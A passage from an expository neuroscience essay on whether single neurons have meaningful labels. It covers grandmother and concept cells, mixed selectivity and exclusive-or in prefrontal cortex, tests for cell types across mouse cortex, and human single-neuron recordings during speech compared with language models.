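Another complication is that the estimate leaves out silent cells. A recording site in the rat hippocampus can have 120 to 140 cells within range, but experimenters typically identify only one to five per electrode, because most of the others never fire during the session. Counting the silent cells would lower the average fraction, so Waydo and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound. Using familiar pictures also raises the estimate. A smaller bias lowers it, because some of the unresponsive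 cells they recorded may have nothing to do with objects. Leaving out half of the unresponsive cells raises the mean from 0.54% to 0.9%.

The silent cells matter to the debate because a true grandmother cell would be silent in almost every session, so the recording method is worst at finding the cells in dispute. But counting silent cells only lowers the average number of things a cell responds to. It doesn't make the Aniston cell, or any other recorded cell, more selective.

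### Bowers and his critics

Bowers opened the modern debate in 2009 with a paper on the biological plausibility of grandmother cells. He defends *localist* coding, in which a unit codes for one familiar word, face or object. Unlike the caricature of the grandmother cell, his version allows many copies of each unit and does not require a cell for every passing event, such as grandmother crying. It also allows a unit to respond weakly to similar things, because Bowers distinguishes what a neuron "codes for" from everything it responds to. In a well-known model of reading, for example, the unit for "blue" becomes partly active when the model receives "blur", because the words share letters, but it is still the unit for "blue".

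Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, object that Bowers never defines "codes for". They suggest, on his behalf, that a unit codes for a thing if the system's knowledge of that thing lies in the unit's connections. For example, if the unit for "time" is removed, the reading model no longer treats "time" as a word, even though all its letter units still work. This definition is reasonable, but it turns the grandmother-cell theory into a claim about what would be lost if the cells were gone, which recordings cannot settle because they show only when cells fire.

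The two sides also disagree about the sampling calculation. Bowers suggested that the 50 to 150 things a cell responds to might all be the same person. Plaut and McClelland reply that $a$ is a fraction of *distinct* things, so if one person made up 0.2% of them, the patient could know only 500 things, which is far too few. This answers Bowers's argument as he made it, but Waydo and colleagues mention another possibility, that these cells signal which things are recent or familiar rather than what they are. The relevant total might then be only the few hundred things that the memory system is currently tracking, and a cell could respond to one or a few of them.

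Plaut and McClelland think the hardest problem for Bowers is to say what counts as one thing. In the 2005 recordings, the Opera House unit responded to two buildings that the patient thought were the same one, and the Aniston unit responded to pictures of Aniston alone but not to pictures of her with Pitt. Rey, De Falco and colleagues (2018), in *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization*, found human cells that responded to several things, which in most cases the patient associated with each other. A cell that responds to two actors from the same television series could be a cell for two people or for one series. Defenders of localist coding can nearly always find a single label that covers the responses, but the more freely they choose labels, the less the theory predicts. The same problem arises for an image model's "Spider-Man neuron", which responds to photographs,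 drawings and the written name.

Distributed theories are also hard to test by recording from single neurons. Bowers took them to predict dense codes, in which each unit responds to many unrelated things, and argued that selective cells refute these theories. Plaut and McClelland deny that their approach makes this prediction. In their networks, the task determines how many units become active. Tasks in which similar inputs need similar outputs favour dense codes, which help with generalisation, while tasks with arbitrary pairings, such as recognising words or faces, favour sparse codes, which reduce interference. This is plausible, but it makes the distributed theory compatible with almost any result a recording could give.

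Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, propose measuring how sparse codes are instead of sorting them into types. Their measure, $a$, is the share of things a cell responds to. For someone who knows 10,000 things, $a$ is 0.01% for a grandmother cell and 50% for a cell in a fully distributed code. Concept cells, at 0.2% to 1%, respond to 20 to 100 times as many things as a grandmother cell, while the cell in a fully distributed code responds to 50 to 250 times as many as a concept cell. Cells in one part of the monkey's temporal cortex respond to about 33% of stimuli. On this view, the brain may use distributed codes in early sensory areas and sparser, more invariant ones higher up.

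Measuring sparseness makes the argument more precise, but it doesn't show whether the things a cell responds to are related. A cell that responds to 100 people from one patient's working life and a cell that responds to 100 unrelated things have the same $a$, but only the first has an obvious label. Plaut and McClelland therefore use a second measure, which they call perplexity, for how unrelated the things are. How distributed the code is also depends on the feature. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025), which covers 721 human cells, reports that they represent five broad categories of picture in a distributed way.

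Quian Quiroga did not treat the Aniston cell as a grandmother cell, but much of the press did, as *The Value of Failure in Science* recounts. Most neuroscientists reject the grandmother-cell theory out of hand, which Bowers blames on conceptual confusion in *Grandmother cells and localist representations* (2017). He is partly right, because many of the standard objections are aimed at a version of the theory with one cell per person. But a version that allows millions of cells for each person, and lets each cell respond to other people too, predicts much the same recordings as a sparse distributed code. Collins and Jin (2006) take a middle position in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, calculating that a grandmother-cell code can be efficient, but only if other cells represent the input in a distributed way.

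### Would anyone miss the selective cells?

Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, accept that grandmother cells may exist but doubt that they do anything. They compare such a cell to a light on a food-serving machine. The light turns green whenever the machine is about to serve salad, but it is not connected to the part that serves food. It would pass any test based on recordings, and the machine would work just as well without it.

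Their main evidence comes from 219 cells in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, recorded while the animal sorted pictures into trees and other things. Thomas and two colleagues had trained a program to do the same sorting from the cells' responses, and it was right 83% of the time. Leaving out the 57 cells that responded only to trees or only to other things made no significant difference to the program's accuracy, but leaving out 49 cells that responded to both categories and preferred one made it much less accurate.

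The result is a good reason not to equate "selective" with "important", but it weakens Bowers's position less than Thomas and French suggest. None of the selective cells responded to every tree, so they were not "tree cells" in his sense, and a tree is a category rather than a familiar individual. The experiment also removed the cells only from an analysis, and the monkey's brain may combine its cells differently than the analysis did.

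Their second argument is that nobody has reported a patient who lost the ability to recognise one familiar person and nothing else. They cite a review of 79 cases in which patients lost broad categories, most often living things. But we would expect this even if the brain had dedicated cells for each person. A stroke destroys whatever tissue it reaches. If the cells for one grandmother lie scattered among cells for other people, no stroke will destroy only those cells, whereas Lettvin's surgeon found and removed such cells one by one.

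Concept cells may not be needed for recognition at all. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that patients who have lost the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive images normally. They suggest that the cells help to store memories instead, and *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes what the cells encode as the building blocks of memory for events. A fair test of whether the brain uses these cells would therefore silence them and check what the patient remembers about Aniston, rather than whether the patient can recognise her.

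### Networks that hold several words at once

Bowers also argues that a brain might need selective cells because dense codes are ambiguous, as when the patterns for *key* and *shoe* together made the pattern for *bell*. Two pairs of items can also become indistinguishable. If four units represent *cat* as 1100, *dog* as 0011, *sun* as 1010 and *pen* as 0101, then *cat* with *dog* and *sun* with *pen* both give 1111, and no later stage can determine which pair is present. Using a separate unit for each word avoids the problem.

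This ambiguity is known as the superposition catastrophe. In 2014 Bowers, Vankov, Damian and Davis tested whether it would lead a network to develop selective units. They trained a recurrent network, one whose units feed back into each other, to hold several words at once in the same set of units. They did not build in a local code, but the network learned units dedicated to single letters and single words, and it learned more of them when it had to hold more words. In 2016 the same group argued from further simulations that the need to avoid this ambiguity helps to explain selective cells in the cortex.

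This prediction extends from networks to brains on the basis of a shared cause. The cause is plausible because people do keep several things in mind at once, but it may not be the only one. *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models*, an abstract of a talk on research from Bowers's laboratory, reports that networks learn highly selective units under several conditions.

The argument also supports sparse codes as much as local ones. If $a$ is 0.54%, 5.4 million of a billion cells respond to each thing. If the cells for different things are independent, two things share only about 29,000 cells. With both in mind, about 1% of the cells for any third thing would be active by chance, whereas all of them would be active if the third thing were present. A system with a billion cells can therefore avoid the catastrophe without dedicating any cell to a single thing. A network with a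 few hundred units has much less room for sparse codes, so selective units may be more useful there.

### Does the response change with the context?

All of these labels come from patients looking at pictures on a laptop. In rats and monkeys, hippocampal cells often change their responses when the surroundings or task changes. If human cells did the same, the "Aniston cell" might respond to Aniston only in one hospital room during one experiment.

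Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested this with stories. For each patient, they found two people, or sometimes places, that the patient's cells responded to. The patient then learned four short stories, two about each. In one, the narrator meets the actor Jackie Chan at the Iguazu Falls at Christmas. Out of 737 units in nine patients, 33 responded more to one person or place than to the other, and only one of those 33 responded differently to the two stories about that person or place. When the patients retold the stories without seeing a picture of the person or place, none of the 22 units the researchers could still analyse responded differently between the two stories.

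Rey and colleagues also tested whether the responses were equivalent, because a failure to find a difference could just mean that the test was weak. The responses were equivalent in at least 95% of cases. A decoder that used all the recorded units identified the right person 84% of the time while the patients were learning the stories. It identified the right story 46% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

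Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, found cells that respond to context. They recorded 3,109 cells from 16 patients, who saw a question such as "Bigger?" or "Older?" and then two pictures to compare. The pictures affected 597 cells, and the question had no effect on 88% of these. One fired whenever the patient saw a biscuit, regardless of the question. Another 127 cells responded to the question but not to which picture appeared. Only 50 cells responded to particular combinations of picture and question, including one that fired to a train only when the question was which picture was brighter.

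The two experiments differ most in what the patients had to do. In the picture task, patients had to keep the question in mind while they looked in order to answer it, whereas they did not have to think about the rest of the story when they saw Jackie Chan's picture. Bausch and colleagues also recorded four times as many cells. Both groups found that a cell's preferred person or object usually stays the same when the context changes, so concept cells do well on this part of the test of breadth.

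The separation between picture cells and question cells is also some evidence that individual cells form a meaningful basis. If the brain represented pictures and questions along arbitrary directions in the space of all cells, nearly every cell would respond to both. But the separation may be less clean than it looks. Bausch and colleagues used only four pictures in each session, chosen because individual cells had responded selectively to them. They also counted an effect only if it would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, so a picture cell with a weak but real response to the question would have counted as unaffected.

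## Prefrontal neurons that respond to several things at once

Cells that respond to particular combinations, like the few Bausch and colleagues found, are much more common in the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead that supports planning and rule-following. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti point out in *Why neurons mix* (2016) that when monkeys learn a demanding task, about 40% of randomly sampled prefrontal cells take part in it. If each cell took part in only one task, two or three tasks would use up all the cells, so the same cells probably take part in several.

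This idea was unpopular at first. In *Mixed selectivity*, Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) recall that someone at a major meeting accused one of them of "turning cortex into a bowl of porridge".

### Pure, linear and nonlinear selectivity

Suppose a monkey sees a circle ($a = 0$) or a square ($a = 1$) while a first rule ($b = 0$) or a second rule ($b = 1$) applies. We can write any cell's average firing rate across the four combinations as

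$$r = r_0 + \alpha a + \beta b + \gamma ab$$

A cell has *pure selectivity* if its rate depends on only one of the two variables. It has *linear mixed selectivity* if both matter and their effects simply add, so that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are not zero but $\gamma$ is. If $\gamma$ is not zero, the cell has *nonlinear mixed selectivity*. An experimenter can calculate $\gamma$ from the four rates as $r(1,1) - r(1,0) - r(0,1) + r(0,0)$. These three hypothetical cells show the difference, in spikes per second:

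| Cell | Circle, rule 1 | Square, rule 1 | Circle, rule 2 | Square, rule 2 | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Linear mixed | 5 | 15 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Nonlinear mixed | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 20 |

A cell responds only to the combination of two inputs if it adds them and fires above its baseline only when the sum exceeds a threshold that neither can reach alone. The third cell therefore needs no special machinery for multiplying. Tye and colleagues note that the ordinary curve relating a neuron's input to its firing rate is nonlinear enough to produce this response. Mixed selectivity differs from superposition because it does not require more variables than cells.

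Whether a cell counts as mixed depends on which variables the experimenter uses. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, give the example of a cell that responds to both the size and the probability of a reward. If its rate follows size times probability, it has nonlinear mixed selectivity for those two variables but pure selectivity for expected value. The same problem arises with Hubel and Wiesel's edge cells in V1, to which Tye and colleagues trace the idea of pure selectivity. If such a cell's rate is an edge's contrast times a factor for its angle, the cell has nonlinear mixed selectivity for contrast and angle.

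### The exclusive-or problem

Suppose the first rule is to press a button for the square, and the second is to press it for the circle. The monkey should then press when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1, a function called *exclusive-or*.

| Picture and rule | $a$ | $b$ | $ab$ | Press? | $a + b - 2ab$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, rule 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | 0 |
| Square, rule 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | 1 |
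| Circle, rule 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes | 1 |
| Square, rule 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no | 0 |

Theorists usually ask what a *linear readout* could compute from a population of cells. Like an artificial neuron, this readout responds if a weighted sum of the cells' firing rates exceeds a threshold $\theta$. It is a reasonable model of a neuron that receives input from these cells.

If the population has one cell for $a$ and one for $b$, no choice of weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ solves the monkey's problem. To stay silent for the circle under rule 1, the readout needs $\theta \geq 0$. To respond in the two "yes" cases, it needs $w_1 > \theta$ and $w_2 > \theta$. But then $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta \geq \theta$, so it also responds to the square under rule 2, when it should stay silent.

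There are 16 yes-or-no functions of two binary variables, because each of the four combinations can get either answer. A linear readout of cells for $a$ and $b$ can compute 14 of them, including "square", "second rule" and "square under the second rule". It can't compute exclusive-or or its opposite.

Adding a linear mixed cell with rate $a + b$ adds no new functions, since giving it weight $w_3$ is the same as adding $w_3$ to both $w_1$ and $w_2$. A cell with rate $ab$ makes all 16 functions available. Exclusive-or is $a + b - 2ab$, so weights of 1, 1 and −2 with a threshold of one half solve the monkey's problem.

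### Why mixing adds dimensions

We can also see this geometrically by treating the rates of three cells as coordinates. With cells for $a$, $b$ and $a + b$, the four combinations lie at (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2). These points are the corners of a parallelogram, all in one plane. The two "yes" points are at opposite corners, and no flat cut can separate them from the other two. Replacing the third cell with $ab$ moves the points to (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). These are the corners of a tetrahedron, and a flat cut can separate any set of them from the rest.

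The *dimensionality* of a population's responses is the number of coordinates needed to specify these points. Fusi and colleagues add one for the baseline, so the parallelogram has dimensionality 3 and the tetrahedron 4. With $p$ combinations, the maximum is $p$. Two variables with $k$ values each give $k^2$ combinations, but pure cells reach a dimensionality of at most $2k - 1$. If each variable has ten values, the limit for pure cells is 19 out of a possible 100.

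The gap between 14 and 16 functions looks small, but it grows quickly. A standard result from geometry says that with $p$ points and dimensionality $d$, the number of yes-or-no functions a linear readout can compute is at most

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{p-1}{k}$$

For $p = 4$ and $d = 3$, this gives $2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14$. For 24 combinations and a dimensionality of 8, it gives 781,312, which is less than 5% of the 16.8 million possible functions.

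To produce high dimensionality, the cells must mix the variables in different ways as well as nonlinearly. A thousand copies of the $ab$ cell add no more dimensions than one. High dimensionality can also make it harder to generalise. Suppose a readout learns to report "square" from trials under the second rule only. Under that rule, $ab$ equals $a$, so the readout may put all its weight on the $ab$ cell. It will then miss every square under the first rule. A readout that relied on the pure cell for $a$ would work under both rules.

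The argument shows that some cells between the senses and the button press must mix variables nonlinearly, but not that most prefrontal cells should, or that their responses must be hard to describe. Four cells that each respond to one combination, such as "circle under rule 2", also give the maximum dimensionality, and each is easy to describe. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. Tye and colleagues point out that no simple circuit could have a cell for every possible mixture, and they suggest that brain rhythms and chemical signals select which variables the cells mix at a given time.

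### Dimensionality in monkeys that remember two objects

The main experimental evidence comes from *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), by Mattia Rigotti, Omri Barak and colleagues. They analysed 237 cells from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two objects in sequence and had to remember both and their order. In some blocks of trials, the monkey then saw a second sequence and signalled whether the two sequences matched. In others, it saw three objects at once and had to look at the two remembered objects in their original order.

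The four objects gave 12 ordered pairs, and the two kinds of test doubled that to 24 conditions. If every cell had pure or linear mixed selectivity, the maximum dimensionality would be 8: one for the baseline, one for the kind of test, and three each for the first and second object.

To measure dimensionality, Rigotti and colleagues divided the conditions into two groups at random, trained a linear readout to tell the groups apart, and tested it on trials it had not seen. They repeated this for many divisions. The more dimensions the responses have, the more of these divisions the readout can learn. Testing on new trials is essential because random variation in firing spreads the responses into extra dimensions, which would otherwise inflate the estimate. The estimate rose with the number of cells and came close to the maximum of 24, but only after the researchers added artificial cells,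 which they made by relabelling the conditions in the real cells' responses. The result therefore depends on the assumption that unrecorded cells are about as varied as the recorded ones.

Rigotti and colleagues also tested whether decoding from the population depended on cells with a conventional preference. They altered the data so that, for example, no cell's average firing rate differed between the two kinds of test. They could still decode the kind of test from the population, because the cells responded differently to particular combinations of test and objects. Comparing only average rates would have revealed no "test-type cells" in the altered data.

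Dimensionality fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. Fusi and colleagues report that the identities of both objects were still easy to decode on those trials, so the monkeys had apparently not missed or forgotten either one. They also report that the fall came from the nonlinear part of the cells' responses, which suggests that the monkeys had not combined the information in the usual way.

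A later experiment in mice found something similar. The mice had to combine two visual cues to know which way to turn for a reward, which is an exclusive-or problem. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports that cells in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, carried 86% less exclusive-or information on error trials. The mice took about as long on these trials as on correct ones, so they had probably not just stopped paying attention. Both results are correlations, though. Something else might disturb both the mixing and the choice, and neither experiment removed the nonlinear part of the responses to see whether the animal failed.

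### Do the cells fall into types?

Even if most prefrontal cells mix variables, they might fall into a few types, in which case ten descriptions could cover ten thousand cells. Kaufman and colleagues call a population with distinct types *categorical* and one without them *category-free*.

The case for category-free mixing began with a 2014 study by David Raposo, Matthew Kaufman and Anne Churchland, who recorded from the posterior parietal cortex of rats. The rats went left or right to report whether a series of clicks, flashes or both was fast or slow. Many cells responded both to the rat's choice and to whether it was hearing or seeing the events. To look for types, the researchers described each cell by an arrow whose direction showed how strongly the cell depended on each variable. If cells came in types, each arrow should form smaller angles with its nearest neighbours than random arrows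 would, but the angles were about what random mixing would produce.

Junya Hirokawa and colleagues (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*. They recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex of rats, the part of the frontal cortex above the eyes, during a task that combined a perceptual judgement with choices about reward. The cells fell into distinct groups, and each group's responses matched one quantity in a model of the rats' decisions, such as confidence. Cells that send signals to the striatum, deep in the brain, encoded one such quantity, the overall value of an option. The researchers identified these cells by their connections, so the evidence for distinct types does not come only from sorting cells by their responses.

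The two results conflict less than they seem to. Confidence depends on both how clear the evidence is and which choice the rat makes, so a neuron that tracks confidence seems to respond to a mix of the two when an experimenter plots its firing rate against evidence and choice. Hirokawa and colleagues found simple labels for their neurons partly because they used the variables of a decision model. The two groups also recorded from different brain areas during different tasks.

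Even when neurons fall into distinct types, a type may not have a simple label. Kaufman and colleagues describe another study of rat orbitofrontal cortex in which the cells formed clear clusters, but every task variable could be decoded from every cluster.

### Testing 43 areas in the same task

Studies are hard to compare when their animals, brain areas and tasks all differ. Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, therefore used recordings of about 14,000 cells from 43 areas of the mouse cortex, all made during the same task. Each mouse turned a wheel to bring an image to the centre of a screen. The image appeared on the same side in 80% of the trials in a block, so the mouse could learn which side to expect.

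Their test for types has several steps:

1. They fit a model that predicts each cell's firing from eight variables, including the image's side and contrast, the mouse's choice, the reward and the movement of its whiskers. The eight coefficients form the cell's *response profile*.
2. A standard program, k-means, divides the profiles in one area into clusters. It assigns each profile to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its profiles, and repeats.
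3. The *silhouette score* measures how distinct the clusters are. For a cell at an average distance $u$ from the others in its cluster and $v$ from those in the nearest other cluster, it is $(v - u)/\max(u, v)$. Distances of 2 and 5 give 0.6, while 4 and 5 give only 0.2.
4. The researchers generate the same number of artificial profiles from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same average and the same correlations between variables. They cluster these too, and repeat this many times.
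5. An area counts as categorical only if its real score is significantly higher than the artificial ones.

Steps 4 and 5 are necessary because k-means divides any data into clusters, whether or not real groups exist. If many cells in an area respond strongly to whisker movement, their profiles form a long cloud, and k-means will cut it into pieces that look like types. In the primary visual cortex, some apparent clusters also showed up in the artificial data.

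Only three areas passed the test for clustering: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and part of the primary area for touch. Clustering weakened from sensory areas towards areas like the prefrontal cortex. Even in those three, the clusters were not well separated and usually depended on several variables. In the visual cortex, these included the image's contrast but also the mouse's choice, its whisker movements and the expected side.

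After the study appeared in *Nature* in 2026, *Upending Decades of Debate*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, summarized it as finding that most neurons are generalists rather than specialists. This summary conflates whether cells fall into types with whether each cell responds to one variable or several. A cell can belong to a clear type and still respond to several variables, and a population without types can include some cells that respond almost purely to one. Suppose each cell's tuning to two variables is drawn as an arrow, with one axis per variable. If cells mix the variables in random proportions, so that arrows point in every direction equally often, 22% of the arrows lie within 10 degrees of an axis, and those cells look almost pure by chance. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports pure cells alongside mixed ones in the prefrontal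 cortex of monkeys, but pure cells alone are not evidence for types. With more variables, however, chance produces far fewer pure cells.

Failing the test is also weaker evidence than passing it. On average, the model in step 1 explained only 16% of the variation in a cell's firing, and errors in the profiles blur any clusters. Kaufman and colleagues warn that such tests quickly lose power as the number of variables grows. But the method can still detect structure. When Posani and colleagues pooled cells from all the areas that had failed, the combined population passed, because different areas specialise in different things. Posani compares this to a map of voters, which shows clear regional patterns from a distance but a mix of opinions within each neighbourhood.

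The mouse task may also have been too simple to reveal types that matter for harder decisions. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* applied a version of the angle test to cells in the medial prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex during a task with two successive stimuli. Both areas showed significant clustering, including the parietal area where Raposo and colleagues had found none in rats. The study's profiles also covered four periods of each trial, so some of the clusters may reflect when cells fire rather than what they respond to. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, Liam Paninski, who worked on the survey with Posani, says one reason for earlier reports of specialists is that experimenters who lower a single electrode can overlook quieter cells that respond to many things.

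### Do flexible populations need random mixing?

If a population consists of $k$ perfect types, it behaves like $k$ large cells, and its dimensionality can be no higher than $k$. Posani and colleagues extended this to imperfect types. They measured dimensionality by how evenly the responses spread across different directions, and calculated that for $M$ conditions and randomly placed types, it can reach at most

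$$\frac{Mk(1+\sigma^2)^2}{1 + M + k(1+\sigma^2)^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is how much cells vary within a type. With 16 conditions and four perfect types ($\sigma = 0$), the limit is about 3. With $\sigma = 1$, it rises to almost 8. Cells that vary within their type can therefore provide much of the flexibility that random mixing provides.

The recordings support this. Posani and colleagues first counted how many of 16 conditions each area could distinguish (from 5 to all 16). They then tested random ways of dividing those conditions into two groups. In almost every area, a linear readout could learn at least 90% of the divisions, and the three areas with types did about as well as the rest. The threshold for success was fairly low, at 65% accuracy when guessing would give 50%. Still, an area can apparently have types and remain flexible, so we can't tell whether prefrontal cells have types from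 the need for flexibility alone.

### Labelling a cell by its strongest variable

Suppose a cell fires at these rates in the monkey's button task:

| | Circle | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Rule 2 | 10 | 15 |

The neuron fires 7.5 spikes a second for the circle and 17.5 for the square, averaged over the rules. Its average over the pictures is 12.5 under both rules. An experimenter who compares these averages will call it a "square cell" and report that it does not respond to the rule.

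If we subtract the 10 extra spikes that the label predicts for a square, we are left with 5 and 10 spikes under rule 1, and 10 and 5 under rule 2. The remainder is 10 whenever the monkey should press the button and 5 whenever it should not. The label correctly describes the cell's largest effect, but it leaves out the part of the response that a linear readout needs to solve the task.

Without noise, each of this cell's four rates would identify one combination of picture and rule, whereas a pure square cell could identify only the picture. Fusi and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the activity of a mixed cell "doesn't mean anything by itself". But real rates vary from trial to trial, so 10 and 15 are easy to confuse, and other cells are needed to tell the two combinations apart.

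A better label for such a cell is its full response formula. The two labels do differently on the five tests:

| Test | "Square cell" | Full response formula |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Poor: the effect of the picture changes with the rule | Fair within one task, uncertain in a new one |
| Range | Poor: a middling rate fits either picture | Fair, if other cells resolve the ambiguity |
| Use | Poor: omits the part that falls on error trials | Indirect evidence, from whole populations |
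| Basis | Poor in most areas; better in some frontal recordings | Poor where mixing is random, since any other direction would do as well |
| Completeness | Poor | Poor |

These cells differ from the edge cells in V1, which have thousands of near-duplicates. Posani and colleagues found that cells rarely duplicate each other's responses, yet each variable is still spread across many of them. Kaufman and colleagues describe the same spread in the hippocampus, where experimenters can discard every "place cell" (a cell that fires when an animal is in a particular spot) and still decode the animal's position from the remaining cells.

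## Single neurons in people who are speaking and listening

A spoken sentence has many more variables than a monkey's button task, which has two or three, all chosen by the experimenter. Each word has a sound, a meaning, a grammatical role and a place among other words. Language also allows the closest comparison between brains and language models, since researchers can give both the same story. As with the concept cells, the recordings come from patients.

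### Labelling what patients say

In June 2026, Jing Cai and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital published a study in *Nature* of eight epilepsy patients in conversation. The conversations were natural and covered many topics, according to NIH's *Researchers discover single-cell brain activity that underlies human speech* (2026). Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Find Individual Neurons That Capture the Building Blocks of Human Speech* reports that the team recorded 579 cells in parts of the frontal and temporal cortex that belong to the brain's language network.

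In most tuning experiments, the experimenter chooses the stimuli and so knows their labels in advance. Nobody chose what these patients said. BrainPost's *Using Large Language Models to Map Grammar in the Brain* explains that language-model technology lets researchers find features in spontaneous speech without designing awkward stimuli. Software analyses the grammar and meaning of each sentence, and the researchers then look for cells whose firing follows the labels. For the invented sentence "The nurse found old keys", the grammatical labels would be:

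| Word | Part of speech | Depends on | Depth in the sentence tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | article | nurse | 2 |
| nurse | noun | found | 1 |
| found | verb | none | 0 |
| old | adjective | keys | 2 |
| keys | noun | found | 1 |

A cell is tuned to part of speech if, across many sentences, it fires at a different rate before nouns than before verbs. *大脑如何构建句子？* (季, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, puts the share of such cells at 9.2%, or about 53 of the 579 cells. The patients had spoken nearly 2,000 sentences. The firing of other cells varied with the links between words or with a word's depth in the sentence's syntax tree. Most tuned cells were tuned to either grammar or meaning, and very few to both.

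If few cells follow grammar and few follow meaning, chance alone would produce little overlap. For example, if 9% of cells followed each, independently, only 0.8% would follow both, or about five cells out of 579. NIH describes the small overlap as a division of labour, but it is evidence that the cortex separates grammar from meaning only if it is smaller than chance would produce.

As a group, the cells carried information about up to five preceding words, and they became active about a second before the patient spoke. The paper also reports that single cells carried different information from the local field potential, the summed electrical activity of the tissue around an electrode. Recording individual cells therefore captures information that the coarser signal would miss.

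According to Mass General, an earlier study at the same hospital found cells that represent single speech sounds and syllables, which let the researchers determine the consonants and vowels a person was about to say.

### Nine classes of word meaning

In *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024) recorded 287 cells in the left prefrontal cortex of 13 people who were awake during brain surgery. Each person listened to about 130 sentences.

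To label the words, the researchers used an *embedding*, a list of 300 numbers for each word, learned from a large collection of English text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers, so "clouds" is closer to "rain" than "dad" is. A clustering program then sorted the words into nine classes: actions, states, objects, food, animals, nature, people and family, names, and relations of space and time. The researchers compared each cell's firing for words in one class with its firing for all other words.

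By this test, 48 of the 287 cells were selective for at least one class. If no cell responded to meaning, about 5%, or 14 cells, would still pass by chance. The effect is therefore real, but perhaps a quarter of the cells labeled selective passed by chance. In the main set of recordings, 16 of the 19 selective cells were selective for only one class.

Calling one of these a "food cell" still overstates its preference. On an index where 0 means equal responses to all classes and 1 means responses to one class only, the 19 cells averaged 0.32. A decoder that used all 48 selective cells identified a word's class 36% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Random samples of the recorded cells gave similar results, so cells outside the selective group also carried information about meaning.

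The labels also depended on the sentence. When seven participants heard the same words in random order, the average index for nine selective cells fell from 0.34 to 0.19. Jamali and colleagues used a language model to measure how predictable each word was from the words before it. Their decoder was right for 26% of the most predictable words but 10% of the least predictable, which is no better than guessing.

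The cells' responses differed more between words that sound the same, such as "sun" and "son", than between words that sound different but belong to the same class, so the cells were not responding to sound alone.

### Words as patterns in the hippocampus

Melissa Franch and colleagues at Baylor College of Medicine recorded from ten patients who were listening to stories. They studied the hippocampus, where researchers found many of the concept cells for people and places, and found that each word produces a pattern across many cells rather than activating a cell of its own. Губайловский reports in *Исследование, основанное на модели LLM, показало, как клетки мозга кодируют значение слов* that the responses reflected meaning even after the researchers accounted for sound and grammar. The OxTalks abstract for Franch's talk compares the patterns to those in BERT, a language model that represents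 the same word differently in different sentences.

A second study from the group, *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026), makes a stronger claim about single cells. It describes 498 cells from 15 patients who heard 47 minutes of stories, or 7,346 words. Each cell seemed to respond to many unrelated words, so Yan and Hayden called the cells "polysemantic", a term they borrowed from research on artificial networks.

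The team extracted 13 recurring patterns of activity and listed the words that drove each one most strongly, to see whether those words were related. The words were more alike than expected by chance on one list, no different from chance on eight, and less alike than expected by chance on four.

Much of the evidence about single cells comes from predicted responses. The researchers fitted a formula that predicts a cell's firing from 100 numbers describing a noun in GPT-2, an early language model, and applied it to 50,000 nouns, most of which never occurred in the stories. A linear formula also gives each cell a preferred axis. As with the face cells, the words that drive a cell most may therefore look unrelated even though the cell follows a simple rule. But this would not explain why some lists were more scattered than chance.

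Yan and Hayden also compared the recorded neurons with simulated concept cells, which they made as selective as Waydo and colleagues had estimated real concept cells to be. The recorded neurons responded much more broadly, and only they reproduced the similarities between words in GPT-2. The GPT-2 comparison is less informative than it looks, because the simulated cells were no more likely to respond to related things than to unrelated ones, whereas many real concept cells are.

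They take their findings as support for superposition in the brain, but mixed selectivity can also produce the polysemantic cells that superposition predicts. The medial temporal lobes have far more cells than there are words in anyone's vocabulary, so superposition would be necessary only if the features were more numerous than words, such as words in particular contexts.

### The influence of earlier words

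Katlowitz, Belanger and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic contextualization in the human hippocampus*, asked how context changes the response to a word. They analysed 356 cells from ten patients who heard the same 47 minutes of stories. In simplified form, their proposal for a cell's response to word $t$ is

$$r_t \approx \mathbf{w} \cdot \Big(\mathbf{e}_t + \sum_k \alpha_k \mathbf{e}_{t-k}\Big)$$

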